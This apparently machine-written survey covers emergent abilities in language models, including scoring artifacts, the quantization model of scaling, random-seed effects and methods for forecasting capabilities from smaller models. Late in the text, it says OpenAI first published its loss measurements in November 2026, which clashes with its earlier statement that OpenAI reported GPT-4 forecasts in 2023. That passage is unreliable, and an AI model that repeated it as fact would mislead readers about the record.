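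### Jumps that remain under continuous scores

If the metric creates a jump, a continuous score for the same task should rise gradually. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) bases a test on this, in which a jump that remains in the continuous score after all cutoffs are removed would be evidence of a real discontinuity.

Several results come close to meeting that standard. Wei found a large kink in the cross-entropy loss itself on the task of turning phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. This challenges the argument's premise that loss on a single task falls smoothly. Scaling laws describe average loss over a large body of text, so loss on one task need not fall smoothly. Du and colleagues also found thresholds in pretraining loss, which appear under continuous scores too.

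Wu and Lo ran a broader comparison of 56 models, using a version of the Brier score that considers only the probability of the correct option relative to the others. Scores on Persian questions became smooth, but scores on MMLU and arithmetic still rose sharply past a threshold. The sharp rise on MMLU may have another cause, since the models were not all trained the same way and some developers prepare models for multiple-choice questions.

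The same study shows how a continuous score can stay flat for reasons unrelated to the metric. One hard MMLU question asks how heat doesn't flow. Small models gave "hot to cold without external energy" a probability of 29% and the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy", 18%, apparently because they overlooked the "doesn't". On such questions, models get worse before they get better, which can offset their progress on easier ones.

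Experiments that control the training data avoid the problem of mixed recipes. In one described in the survey, Gu and colleagues trained models on a mixture of web text and invented biographies. Below a critical share of biographies, the models memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. The transition at that share appeared in the loss on held-out text as well as in accuracy, and another occurred as model size increased. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models differing only in their random seed fall into separate groups even under a continuous score.

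Evidence from within a single training run is also mixed. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) compares the probabilities a model gives to a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical version of it. For most rules of grammar, the gap between them widened during the same part of training in which accuracy rose, while the overall loss fell smoothly. The accuracy metric therefore did not create the improvement. But a gap that widens over many steps may still widen gradually, so this is better evidence of a delayed change than of a sudden one.

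Hu and colleagues found a subtler problem for the formula p^L. If a success rate P follows the smooth model, then

ln(−ln P) = ln k − a ln N

where k is a constant, so plotting the left side against ln N gives a straight line. When an answer requires several steps that improve at different rates, the easy steps soon contribute almost no loss and the slowest-improving step dominates. The line then bends towards slower improvement. On five of eight tasks that required models to pick up unusual patterns from examples, it bent the other way, so improvement accelerated. Multiplying smooth steps together can't produce this.

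Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain more than one method for the task, and that a better method takes over as models grow. A curve that assumes two methods fitted the results more closely, but it also had more constants to adjust. Each task had only 20 test questions, and the researchers call their own check of this explanation superficial. Their result is a good reason to doubt that the p^L formula covers every case, but so far it gives little support to any particular alternative.

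### Tasks where only a complete answer counts

Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump increases gradually with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises steeply. The blog post concludes that not every emergent ability is a mirage, because many real tasks are also pass-or-fail. A proof with one false step doesn't prove the theorem, and a program with one wrong line may not run. It is also often impossible to break a hard task into simpler, predictable parts before anyone has solved it.

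The arithmetic of long tasks makes small improvements very valuable. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculated how many steps a model can complete with an overall success rate s if each step succeeds with probability p and the model never corrects an error:

H = ln s / ln p

With a per-step accuracy of p = 0.99, a model has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. With p = 0.999, it has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step makes the task ten times longer, but would be hard to notice on a test of single steps.

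Real models depart from this formula in both directions. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each and had them keep a running total as words came in. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first word, but when it had to answer without written reasoning, its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. By inserting errors into the record of earlier turns, the researchers showed that earlier mistakes made later ones more likely, except in recent reasoning models.

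*On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (2024) tested models on operating apps. A fine-tuned model got 64% to 71% of steps right and completed 21.3% of five-step tasks and 7.6% of six-step tasks. If step errors were independent, it would complete 11% to 18% of five-step tasks and 7% to 13% of six-step tasks. These predictions are roughly the right size, but the predicted drop from five steps to six is much smaller than the observed one.

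### What the argument refutes

Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper concludes more narrowly that some abilities reported as emergent are probably products of the analysis, and it expressly doesn't claim that language models can't have emergent abilities. The evidence supports this narrower conclusion. A jump in exact-match accuracy isn't enough to show that the model changed suddenly, and a model that scores zero on a small test may still have the ability.

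The argument doesn't change the fact that accuracy rises steeply. A model that adds correctly once in a thousand attempts can't add for any practical purpose, but a larger model that is right nine times in ten can. Smooth improvement in a model's outputs also doesn't rule out internal reorganisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that metrics explain some reported jumps but not all, and that nobody yet knows how to tell in general which ones reflect a real change of mechanism.

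The p^L formula removes an apparent difficulty for the scale account by showing how smooth scaling laws can produce steep benchmark curves. Jumps that remain under continuous scoring count only against the stronger claim that ability on every task improves gradually as loss falls.

The argument weakens one kind of evidence for the domain account, although it does not directly show whether p rises because of general pretraining or targeted practice. Suppose a new model improves equally on every task, with p rising from 0.9 to 0.99. Its score rises by 9 points on tasks with one-token answers and by 55 points on tasks with ten-token answers. If the tasks with longer answers are in mathematics and code, the gain will look specific to those domains. Comparing gains across domains therefore requires tests with similar scoring rules and answer lengths.

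The argument about metrics weakens the sudden-change account the most. GPT-3's arithmetic was one of its best-known examples, but accuracy on short tests can no longer support the account. The remaining evidence for it is the jumps in continuous scores and the reorganisations that researchers have observed inside small models.

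## Whether smooth curves are made of many small jumps

The average loss can fall smoothly even if some abilities arrive suddenly, as long as different abilities arrive at different times. The scale and sudden-change accounts could then both be right. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) expresses this idea as a formula.

### The quantization model

Michaud and colleagues make three assumptions. Predicting text depends on a long list of separate skills and facts, which they call quanta, and a model has either learned a given one or it hasn't. Models learn the most used ones first. And the share of predictions that need the k-th most used skill follows a power law:

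p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, which makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose each prediction needs just one skill, and learning that skill lowers the loss on those predictions from b to a. A model with the first n skills then has an average loss of

L_n = a + (b − a) × Σ p_k, summed over k > n

For large n, an integral is a good approximation to the sum:

L_n ≈ a + (b − a) × n^−α / (α × ζ(α+1))

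The loss above a therefore falls as n^−α, a smooth power law, although the model learned every skill in a single jump.

The arithmetic is easiest with α = 1, b = 1 and a = 0, which make p_k equal to 0.608/k².

| Skills learned | Loss remaining | Drop from the next skill | Drop as a share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.058 | 0.0050 | 8.7% |
| 100 | 0.0060 | 0.000060 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.00061 | 0.00000061 | 0.1% |

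After a model has learned n skills, the next one removes about α/n of the remaining loss, so the steps soon become too small to see. For language, α is much smaller than 1. Michaud and colleagues measured it as 0.083 on six sizes of Pythia model, leaving out a seventh that did not fit the trend. At that value, a model must learn over 4,000 times as many skills to halve the remaining loss.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" assumes that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, so the exponent for model size is also α. If learning a skill takes a fixed number of examples, the rarest skill that a model can learn from D tokens is the one for which D × p_n equals that number. Then n grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the exponent for data is α/(α+1), which is always smaller than α.

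The evidence for this last prediction has weakened. With the original Chinchilla exponent for parameters, the prediction gives a data exponent of 0.25, fairly close to the published 0.28. But in Epoch AI's re-fit, the data exponent is larger than the parameter exponent, contrary to the prediction. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. The derivation has still been useful. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies it to developers who are running out of new text. Repeating old text adds no new rare skills, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much distinct text there is.

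### Looking for the steps

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data. A small network received 100 random bits and a task number, and was trained to determine whether three particular bits contained an odd number of ones. There were 500 tasks, each using its own set of three bits, and their frequencies followed a power law. On each task the loss stayed flat and then dropped, while the average over all tasks fell smoothly. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, used 64 similar tasks and found that the fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the fall in a typical task. These experiments show that many small jumps can produce a smooth curve, but the experimenters had built the separate skills into the data.

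The pattern is less clear in real text, where the Pythia models' loss dropped at one particular size on some tokens but improved at several sizes on most. Michaud and colleagues explain this by saying that most tokens depend on several skills. But then no single curve can count against the hypothesis, because a sharp curve can be attributed to one skill and a gradual curve to many. The researchers say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete, and they accept that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation.

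"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also tried to find the skills directly. It grouped 10,000 tokens so that similar changes to the smallest Pythia model's parameters would improve its predictions of the tokens in each group. One group contained numbers that continued a sequence. Ranked from largest to smallest, the groups shrank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, against an expected −1.08. The uncertainty in that exponent is at least 0.2, and the same method gave −1.1 on the artificial tasks, where the true exponent was −1.4. The agreement is therefore only weak evidence that smooth curves are made of many small jumps.

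Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They did over 110 training runs on real text, with up to 6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, and followed the loss on individual tokens. A token's loss typically stayed on a plateau, fell over a limited stretch of training and levelled off. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and recorded the curve's midpoint. The number of midpoints at each stage of training followed a power law. Using only these midpoints and a single average shape for the fall, the researchers could reconstruct how fast the overall loss was falling. When they gave more weight to text due to be learned at the current stage of training, validation loss fell 11% faster.

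This makes it hard to argue that the average is smooth because every token improves along the same power law. The individual falls may still be gradual, because an S-shaped curve can be wide. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) also describes models that gradually built up internal features before suddenly mastering a task, much as in grokking. "Learned whole" may therefore describe a model's answers better than its internal learning.

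### Combinations of skills

Most useful tasks need several skills at once. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) assumes that every passage of text requires a few skills drawn at random from a very large set. In one example, councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". Working out who "they" are takes grammar, an understanding of causes and some knowledge of demonstrations. The paper defines competence at a skill as the share of comprehension questions that the model answers correctly on passages requiring that skill, so competence can take any value from 0 to 1. It also assumes that the error rate on these questions closely tracks how far the model's loss is above the lowest possible.

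Their main result is that scaling extends the theory's guarantees from single skills to combinations of skills. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of passages. The developer increases parameters and data tenfold each, which takes about a hundred times the compute and, with the 2022 Chinchilla exponents, roughly halves the loss above the ideal. Mistakes fall to 5% of passages. If the passages are then joined at random in twos, at most 10% of the joined passages contain a mistake, the same share as before the increase. Each joined passage uses twice as many skills, which can be grouped into as many pairs as there were skills in a single passage. The theory's earlier guarantees about single skills therefore now apply to pairs. Another tenfold increase extends them to sets of four, and a third to sets of eight.

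With 10,000 basic skills there are about 10³² ways to choose eight in order, and a training set of 10¹³ tokens can contain almost none of them. A model that is competent at most of these combinations can't have practised them all. This gives the scale account a possible answer to the objection that models only do well at what they have practised. But Arora and Goyal's theory guarantees such competence only on text like the training data, and it assumes that skills mix at random. If legal reasoning and organic chemistry hardly ever occur in the same passage, the theory can predict little about how a model will handle a chemical patent dispute. It also can't predict how fast loss falls within one field, such as mathematics.

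The two theories disagree about what a skill is. Michaud and colleagues treat a skill as something a model either has or lacks, whereas Arora and Goyal think competence grows gradually and prefer the phrase "slow emergence". Both theories could be useful approximations at different levels of detail, but evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the other.

### When the random seed decides

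Averaging over training runs can hide jumps too. Researchers usually train one model of each size, but Zhao and colleagues, in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small transformers of each size, varying only the random seed. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common score jumped when successes came to outnumber failures.

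An invented example shows how this can mislead. Successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 5%. Across four model sizes, the share of runs that succeed rises from 10% to 30%, 60% and 90%, so the average score rises steadily from 14% to 31%, 56% and 82%. A laboratory that trains one model of each size might get 5%, 5%, 90% and 90%, and report that the ability emerges at the third size. With other random seeds, the ability could have appeared at the second or fourth size.

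Models still needed a minimum number of layers to succeed. One-layer models failed at every width, and very successful runs first appeared abruptly at three layers. But most runs did not succeed until the models were much larger, so the size at which an ability becomes common may greatly overstate the size needed to learn it.

Zhao and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 language models on MMLU. Training 80 large models from scratch would have been too expensive, so they randomised the last attention layer and the output layer and continued training on news mixed with MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU data, most copies of the half-billion-parameter model scored near zero. At 10% they split into two groups, and above 20% they all scored around chance or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reliably reached that level at 10%. More MMLU data therefore had much the same effect as more parameters. The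 split was largely between copies that answered in the required format and copies that didn't, so it is weaker evidence about knowledge than the benchmark's name might suggest.

The 80 runs still fell into two groups when scored on a continuous scale, but their ordinary training losses formed a single cluster. This is a difficulty for the version of the scale explanation based on loss, because models with very similar average losses can apparently differ in whether they have a particular ability.

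### Sparse attention patterns

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the same randomness within training runs, and for its cause. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, each trained with ten seeds and saved at least every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. In the main test, they gave the model a string followed by a copy missing its last token. They counted the ability as present once the model gave the missing token a higher probability than any other.

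All ten models succeeded at 160 million parameters and at 410 million, but some smaller ones never did. The ability appeared at very different training steps depending on the seed, and earlier on average in larger models. In the plotted run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints. Because probability is a continuous measure, all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the jump.

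To find out what had changed, the researchers compared the first copy that had the ability with the copy saved just before it. They focused on attention patterns, the weights each attention head gives to earlier tokens. For each head, they recorded its pattern as the later copy processed the prompt, then ran the earlier copy on the same prompt with that pattern forced onto the same head. They kept the 16 heads whose patterns most changed the probability of the right token. Forcing all 16 patterns onto the earlier copy together recovered most of the later copy's performance. One of these heads attended to the previous token and another to the token to be copied, as in induction heads, and the task needed both.

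The results were similar on three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence received something. To do these tasks, the earlier model evidently needed little more than the right attention patterns.

The experiment leaves it less clear how sudden the change was, or whether it amounts to one skill. Neighbouring copies of the model are about 2 billion training tokens apart, so the rise could have been fairly gradual. The researchers also chose the 16 heads using the same prompt they used to measure the recovery. When they tried several copying prompts, the ability appeared at different steps for different prompts, so if copying is a quantum, it does not seem to arrive all at once. In the 410-million-parameter models, the important heads for different prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with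 about 5% for heads chosen at random.

Artificial tasks helped explain why these patterns are hard to learn. In one, a one-layer transformer read 16 random bits and produced 16 new ones, each depending on three of the originals. The loss fell in stages, and the drop the researchers examined came as two attention heads began attending to the three bits that one output depended on. When the researchers biased the attention towards the right bits from the start, the model learned smoothly and almost immediately. In another task, each output depended on a small window in a row of cells. With 512 cells in the row, models made no progress in 10,000 training steps, but with the attention biased correctly they began to improve after about 100.

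Models with more attention heads did better on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head can learn a useful pattern independently, so extra heads raise the chance that at least one will learn it. This would explain how a smooth increase in size can produce earlier and more reliable jumps.

How often a skill is used probably isn't the only thing that decides when a model learns it, since a common pattern may be very hard to find. Minniti and colleagues therefore rank skills by dividing how often each is needed by how hard it is to learn, given what the model already knows. For instance, a network that has learned to square numbers should learn x⁸ much more easily.

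### The order in which skills appear

Skills can appear at random times but still in a consistent order. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "implicit curriculum", in which models acquire skills in a stable order and learn the parts of a task before the whole. The researchers tested models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 tasks. Some tasks were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and others combined steps, such as making that change and then putting the result in capitals. The researchers dated each ability by when the model first passed a fixed accuracy.

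Different models learned the tasks in a similar order. The rank correlation between pairs of models, where 1 means the same order, ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. Copying came early, followed by simple changes to words, then translation, and finally many harder tasks. The correlation was 0.87 between Amber, which was trained mainly on natural language, and Crystal, whose training mix included much more code. The choice of data therefore seems to have had little effect on the order of simple skills.

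Composite tasks appeared no earlier than their parts in 54 of 76 cases, so the claim about parts and wholes holds only as a tendency. In 19 cases they appeared before one of the parts, and in 3 before both. The agreement between models also weakened substantially when Liu and colleagues defined emergence as reaching a fraction of each model's own best score. A weak model can reach that threshold early while still being bad at the task, so a fixed threshold is probably better, but the level of agreement depends on this choice.

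Models can learn tasks in the same order even if they learn a given task at very different times. If one model learns a task at step 1,000 and another at step 2,000, their rankings of the tasks may still agree when the other tasks are spread from step 100 to step 100,000. Some of the variation between seeds has a visible cause. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their seed, and their ability to copy repeated sequences appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. An attention head that attends to the previous token formed about 975 steps before this ability appeared, and the runs formed the head in almost exactly the same order as they later gained the ability.

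Wang and colleagues also found that the loss on a given token tends to fall at a similar time in runs with different seeds. Chance may therefore matter most for abilities near the limit of what a model of a given size can learn. That would fit Zhao's experiments, where runs with different seeds gave different results at intermediate model sizes or with small amounts of relevant data.

### Frontier models and possible refutations

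There is less evidence for larger models. Baherwani's models all had fewer than a billion parameters and performed elementary tasks, and Zhao's language models had randomised layers. Wang and Liu studied models of up to 6 and 13 billion parameters respectively, but neither tested whether removing a mechanism removes an ability. Frontier models almost certainly learn to copy strings whatever their random seed. If chance still matters for them, it should affect much harder abilities, but training ten frontier models to test this would cost too much.

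These experiments also did not study RLVR. Under the quantization model, adding thousands of mathematics problems to the training data makes certain skills useful more often, so the AI system learns them earlier. The theory could therefore account for domain training as well as scale and sudden change, with compute determining how many skills a system learns and the data determining which it learns first. This is plausible, but it extends the theory well beyond what has been tested.

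One large jump late in training would be the clearest evidence against the original quantization model. With α = 0.083, once a model has learned 1,000 skills, learning the next one should remove less than 0.01% of the remaining loss. A single jump that removed 5% would be about 600 times larger than predicted. The bump that accompanies induction heads is not a counterexample, because it comes very early in training, when the theory allows large steps. A fair test would keep the data mix and learning-rate schedule fixed and check that the jump appeared in most seeds.

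The version that accounts for difficulty is harder to refute, because a skill that is useful almost everywhere but very hard to learn could arrive late and cause such a jump. Researchers would have to estimate the skill's difficulty beforehand. Otherwise, they could explain any late jump by calling the skill hard. If copies of a model saved at short intervals during training showed the loss on most individual tokens falling as gradually as the average, then the smooth average curve would not be made of many small jumps.

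The idea that smooth benchmark curves are made of many small jumps would fail if hundreds of unrelated abilities appeared together at one model size, in nearly every seed and under continuous scores. Averaging over tasks or runs would not smooth out such a change. It would mean the model had reorganised on a scale that no experiment has yet found.

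## Whether new capabilities can be predicted from smaller models

Developers want to predict what a large model will be able to do before they pay to train it, and their attempts also test the competing explanations of capability gains. If scale explains the gains, forecasts based on compute should mostly succeed. If capabilities change suddenly, those forecasts should fail near a threshold. If domain training explains the gains, they should be wrong in the domains the training targeted.

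### Forecasting in two steps

Most forecasts of benchmark scores go through the answer loss, which is the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the tokens of the correct answer after reading the question. It is a narrower measure than pretraining loss. The developer trains several small models, measures their answer loss B, and fits a power law in training compute C:

B = E + A × (C/10¹⁸)^−α

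An S-shaped curve then converts the answer loss into accuracy:

accuracy = 1/(1 + e^(sB − b))

E is the lowest possible loss on the task, s sets how steep the second curve is, and accuracy reaches 50% when B = b/s. In an invented example, E = 0.5, A = 1.5, α = 0.2, s = 5 and b = 5.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Answer loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 2.00 | 0.7% |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.45 | 10% |
| 10²⁰ | 1.10 | 38% |
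| 10²¹ | 0.88 | 65% |

A developer who had trained the first three models could fit both curves and forecast 65% for the fourth.

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, used small models to forecast a larger model's score on CORE, a benchmark that averages 22 tasks on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They trained the small models with about 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP and fitted curves for 17 of the tasks. To estimate the score on all 22, they averaged the 17 predicted scores and multiplied by 0.869, a factor they had also fitted. The forecast for a model with 7.4 billion parameters and eight times the largest compute in the fit was 0.3837, and the model scored 0.3865.

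This is a very good result, though it comes from a single large model. The published margin of 0.0015 reflects only changes in the worked examples shown to the model, not uncertainty in the curves. Errors on different tasks may also have cancelled out. But a 50-point error on one task would have moved the average by 0.023, about eight times the average's actual error, so there was probably no error that large unless another task offset it.

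The best-known forecasts come from OpenAI, which reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also used models with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from the HumanEval test. It recorded these forecasts before training ended, and they were mostly accurate, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group of problems. On another test, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

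Both teams forecast the growth of abilities that their smaller models already showed to some degree. OpenAI used only problems that every small model used to fit the trend had solved at least once in many attempts. Chen and colleagues left out five tasks on which their standard models scored too close to chance or did not improve steadily enough with training. This was sensible because there was no trend to extend, but it excludes the cases in which a new ability would appear with no sign of it in smaller models.

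### Why many forecasts fail

Each step of the forecast can introduce an error, and the second step can magnify an error from the first. In the invented example, if the largest model's answer loss turned out 0.05 higher than forecast, its accuracy would be 59% instead of 65%. The same error would change the smallest model's accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

Researchers at Apple therefore tried to skip the middle step. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) kept the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed and found that the logarithm of accuracy followed a simple power law in compute on several popular benchmarks:

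−ln(accuracy) = k × C^−a

Benchmark accuracy can be predicted directly from training compute if the negative logarithm of accuracy shrinks at a steady rate as compute grows. For example, if a model scores 10% and each tenfold increase in compute halves that logarithm, the next three models should score 32%, 56% and 75%. Krajewski and colleagues found that this method extrapolated better than the two-step one, which predicts loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. OpenAI had used a similar formula to predict GPT-4's programming scores.

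Multiple-choice tests have a further problem, because the answer loss does not depend on how the model divides probability among the wrong options. In 2024, Schaeffer and a different group of colleagues traced many failed forecasts to this. Suppose two models each give the correct option a probability of 0.30, so their answer loss is the same, and each gives the three wrong options a total of 0.39. One splits that total into 0.35, 0.02 and 0.02, and gets the question wrong. The other splits it into 0.15, 0.13 and 0.11, and gets it right.

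Schaeffer's team traced the calculation from the log-probability of the correct answer to the final score and found that the link with compute weakened at successive stages. To predict the final score, a forecaster would also have to predict the probability of each wrong option, which the researchers thought might be possible. The problem disappears once a model gives the correct option more than half of the probability, since no other option can then have a higher probability. It can also shrink when a forecaster averages over thousands of questions, as long as the typical split among wrong options stays similar across models. That may be why Chen and colleagues forecast well even though half of their tasks were multiple-choice.

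It is unclear how often forecasts succeed. Lourie and colleagues reanalysed published results in 2025 and found that only 39% of tasks scaled predictably. The rest included tasks with breakthroughs, but also tasks where larger models did worse, scores rose and fell, or noise hid any trend. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could also alter the trend completely. Most tasks were therefore hard to forecast with the usual methods, but only the breakthroughs look like evidence for sudden change.

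Some failed predictions may come from the small models rather than the task. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied how loss depends on hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations of settings brought the loss close to the best achievable, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A laboratory that tried four combinations at each size would therefore have a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. Its small models would often perform worse than they could, so the trend fitted to them would be wrong. With 4 or 16 combinations per size, the researchers could not reliably estimate a scaling law, but with 256 they got an accurate one.

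Even well-tuned small models can't support forecasts for much larger ones. Lourie and colleagues estimated the same scaling law several times, each time from 128 runs at each of four model sizes. The curves agreed closely near the data but diverged at larger scales, because each gave a different estimate of the lowest possible loss. Small models' losses are still far above that minimum, so they provide little information about its value.

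### When compute is the wrong variable

A forecast can also fail because something other than compute has changed. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores from thousands of models and estimated the best accuracy developers could reach after post-training for a given amount of pretraining compute. They defined "best" as the level that only 2% of models should exceed, to limit the effect of outliers. At 10²⁴ FLOP, they estimated this level at 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark.

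The researchers fitted these limits to models from one period and tested them on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the limit stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. An error of two points could still mean that 4% of models exceeded the limit, twice the intended share. The limit for MATH moved most, as newer models outperformed older ones at the same compute. The researchers compared only models within the range of compute they had already seen, which is a good test of whether a relationship lasts over time but doesn't test whether it can predict the performance of larger models.

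The contrast was clearer among frontier models. Scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose with compute, but Zhang and colleagues found no such pattern on MATH or the mock AIME problems. On the domain account, RLVR could explain the difference, since pretraining compute doesn't include it. The comparison can't establish that RLVR was the cause, because the models also varied in age, data and design. But it is good evidence that pretraining compute alone leaves out something important for predicting mathematical ability.

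Changes to pretraining can also make forecasts inaccurate. Chen and colleagues added layers to their large model partway through training, and its loss fell faster with compute than a standard model's. A standard model would have needed about 1.8 times as much compute to reach the same loss, and the researchers project that this factor would rise to 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP. Because a scaling law predicts loss only for a given training recipe, someone extending the standard model's curve would have underestimated the new design's performance, and by more as budgets grew.

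### Fine-tuning to find a threshold

When every small model scores at the level of guessing, both two-step and direct forecasts have little evidence to extrapolate from. In 2024, Snell and colleagues proposed using fine-tuning, which lowers the threshold at which an ability appears. The forecaster fine-tunes several small models on different amounts of data and records how the threshold moves. Less data should bring it closer to the threshold for models with no fine-tuning, so the forecaster estimates that threshold by extending the trend towards zero fine-tuning data.

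The MMLU thresholds that Dominguez-Olmedo's team found show why predicting from smaller models is difficult. Cutting the fine-tuning data from 64,000 examples to 6,400 raised the threshold tenfold. Another tenfold rise at 640 examples would put it well above the threshold for models with no fine-tuning. The rise must therefore level off somewhere, and a forecaster with only small models has to estimate where without observing it.

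Snell and colleagues tested their method on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (a test of everyday reasoning) and CoLA (a test of whether sentences are grammatical). Large models could already do all four, so the researchers could make forecasts as if the results were unknown and then check them. In some cases they correctly predicted whether an ability would appear in models with up to four times the compute. This is progress on the hardest version of the problem, but a fourfold increase is small. The Word in Context ability appeared between the two largest PaLM models, which differed by nearly nine times in parameters alone.

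The method also needs a task, a way to score it and examples. A laboratory could use it for early warning of an ability that somebody already suspects is coming, such as writing working software exploits, but not of one that nobody has thought to test.

### Reading an expert's solution

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) looks for signs of progress that appear before a model can produce correct answers. A model that can't solve a problem may still predict the right next step when given the steps before it. The researchers give a model a solution written by a human expert or a stronger model and measure how well it predicts each token. One of their 80 measures is how often the solution's next token is among the model's top five predictions. Others give more weight to rare words or to places where the model is uncertain.

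The researchers fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, and forecast its accuracy at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. The typical error across ten benchmarks was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from ordinary loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute.

| Benchmark | Error using expert solutions (points) | Error using loss (points) | Error using compute (points) |
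|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |

The new measures gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks, so their advantage comes from avoiding the largest errors. They followed smooth curves on much harder tests, including AIME and competitive programming, but there the researchers extrapolated the measures rather than the model's accuracy. Because these forecasts follow one model through longer training, it is unclear whether the method could predict a large model's performance from a small one.

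In a separate experiment, researchers used models with only a few million parameters to predict which of two collections of training data would produce the better billion-parameter model. They compared 25 collections, and their best measure ranked over 85% of the pairs correctly with about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute. Choosing the better of two collections is easier than predicting a score, but developers often have to make that choice.

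### Whether loss reveals which abilities come next

All these methods require someone to choose a task first. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's response to OpenAI's loss data: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". A forecaster might know next year's loss to three decimal places and still not know whether it will bring better essays or the ability to break into a bank's computers. Smooth loss curves could therefore give false reassurance, because which capabilities appear matters far more for safety than the loss itself.

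The complaint is a little unfair if taken literally. OpenAI first published these measurements in November 2026, so outsiders could not have used its scale to score predictions before then. Researchers have also found that some useful abilities improve smoothly as loss falls. Google reported in 2020 that people's ratings of its Meena chatbot improved almost linearly as perplexity fell. The forecasts for GPT-4 and for CORE also included numerical predictions for particular tasks.

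But these replies are limited, because chat ratings and CORE are averages over many abilities, and the forecasters knew in advance what they wanted to measure. Nobody seems to have used a loss curve to correctly predict both an important ability that no existing model had and the loss at which it would appear.

Lourie and colleagues offer a better reply, which accepts that new abilities often can't be named in advance. Citing earlier experiments, they argue that models trained on the same data have the same abilities whenever they have the same loss, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. If so, a developer who finds a way to reach a given loss with fewer resources also needs fewer resources to get the abilities that come with it, and can make this improvement without knowing what those abilities are.

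This works only approximately even when the data stay the same. The models that Chen and colleagues grew during training were slightly better at predicting correct answers than the general trend for models with the same validation loss. The link can be much weaker when the data or post-training differ. Across 18 finished reasoning models, the proxy-metrics researchers found that loss on web text had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with scores on hard benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A combination of their own measures reached 0.81. The low figure is unsurprising because post-training for reasoning isn't meant to make a model better at predicting web pages, but it rules out using loss alone to compare such models.

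A policy could also use loss without predicting abilities. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal, each company would agree not to cross a given limit, based on loss and other measurements, until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. The company could test for new abilities at each limit instead of forecasting them. This seems the most practical answer to Yudkowsky, though it depends on the limits being close enough together that no dangerous ability arrives between two tests, and on the testers looking for the right things. The timing may also be hard to plan, because loss is predictable from compute under a fixed recipe but not necessarily from the date, as the break that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's trend shows.

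### Unpredictable does not mean discontinuous

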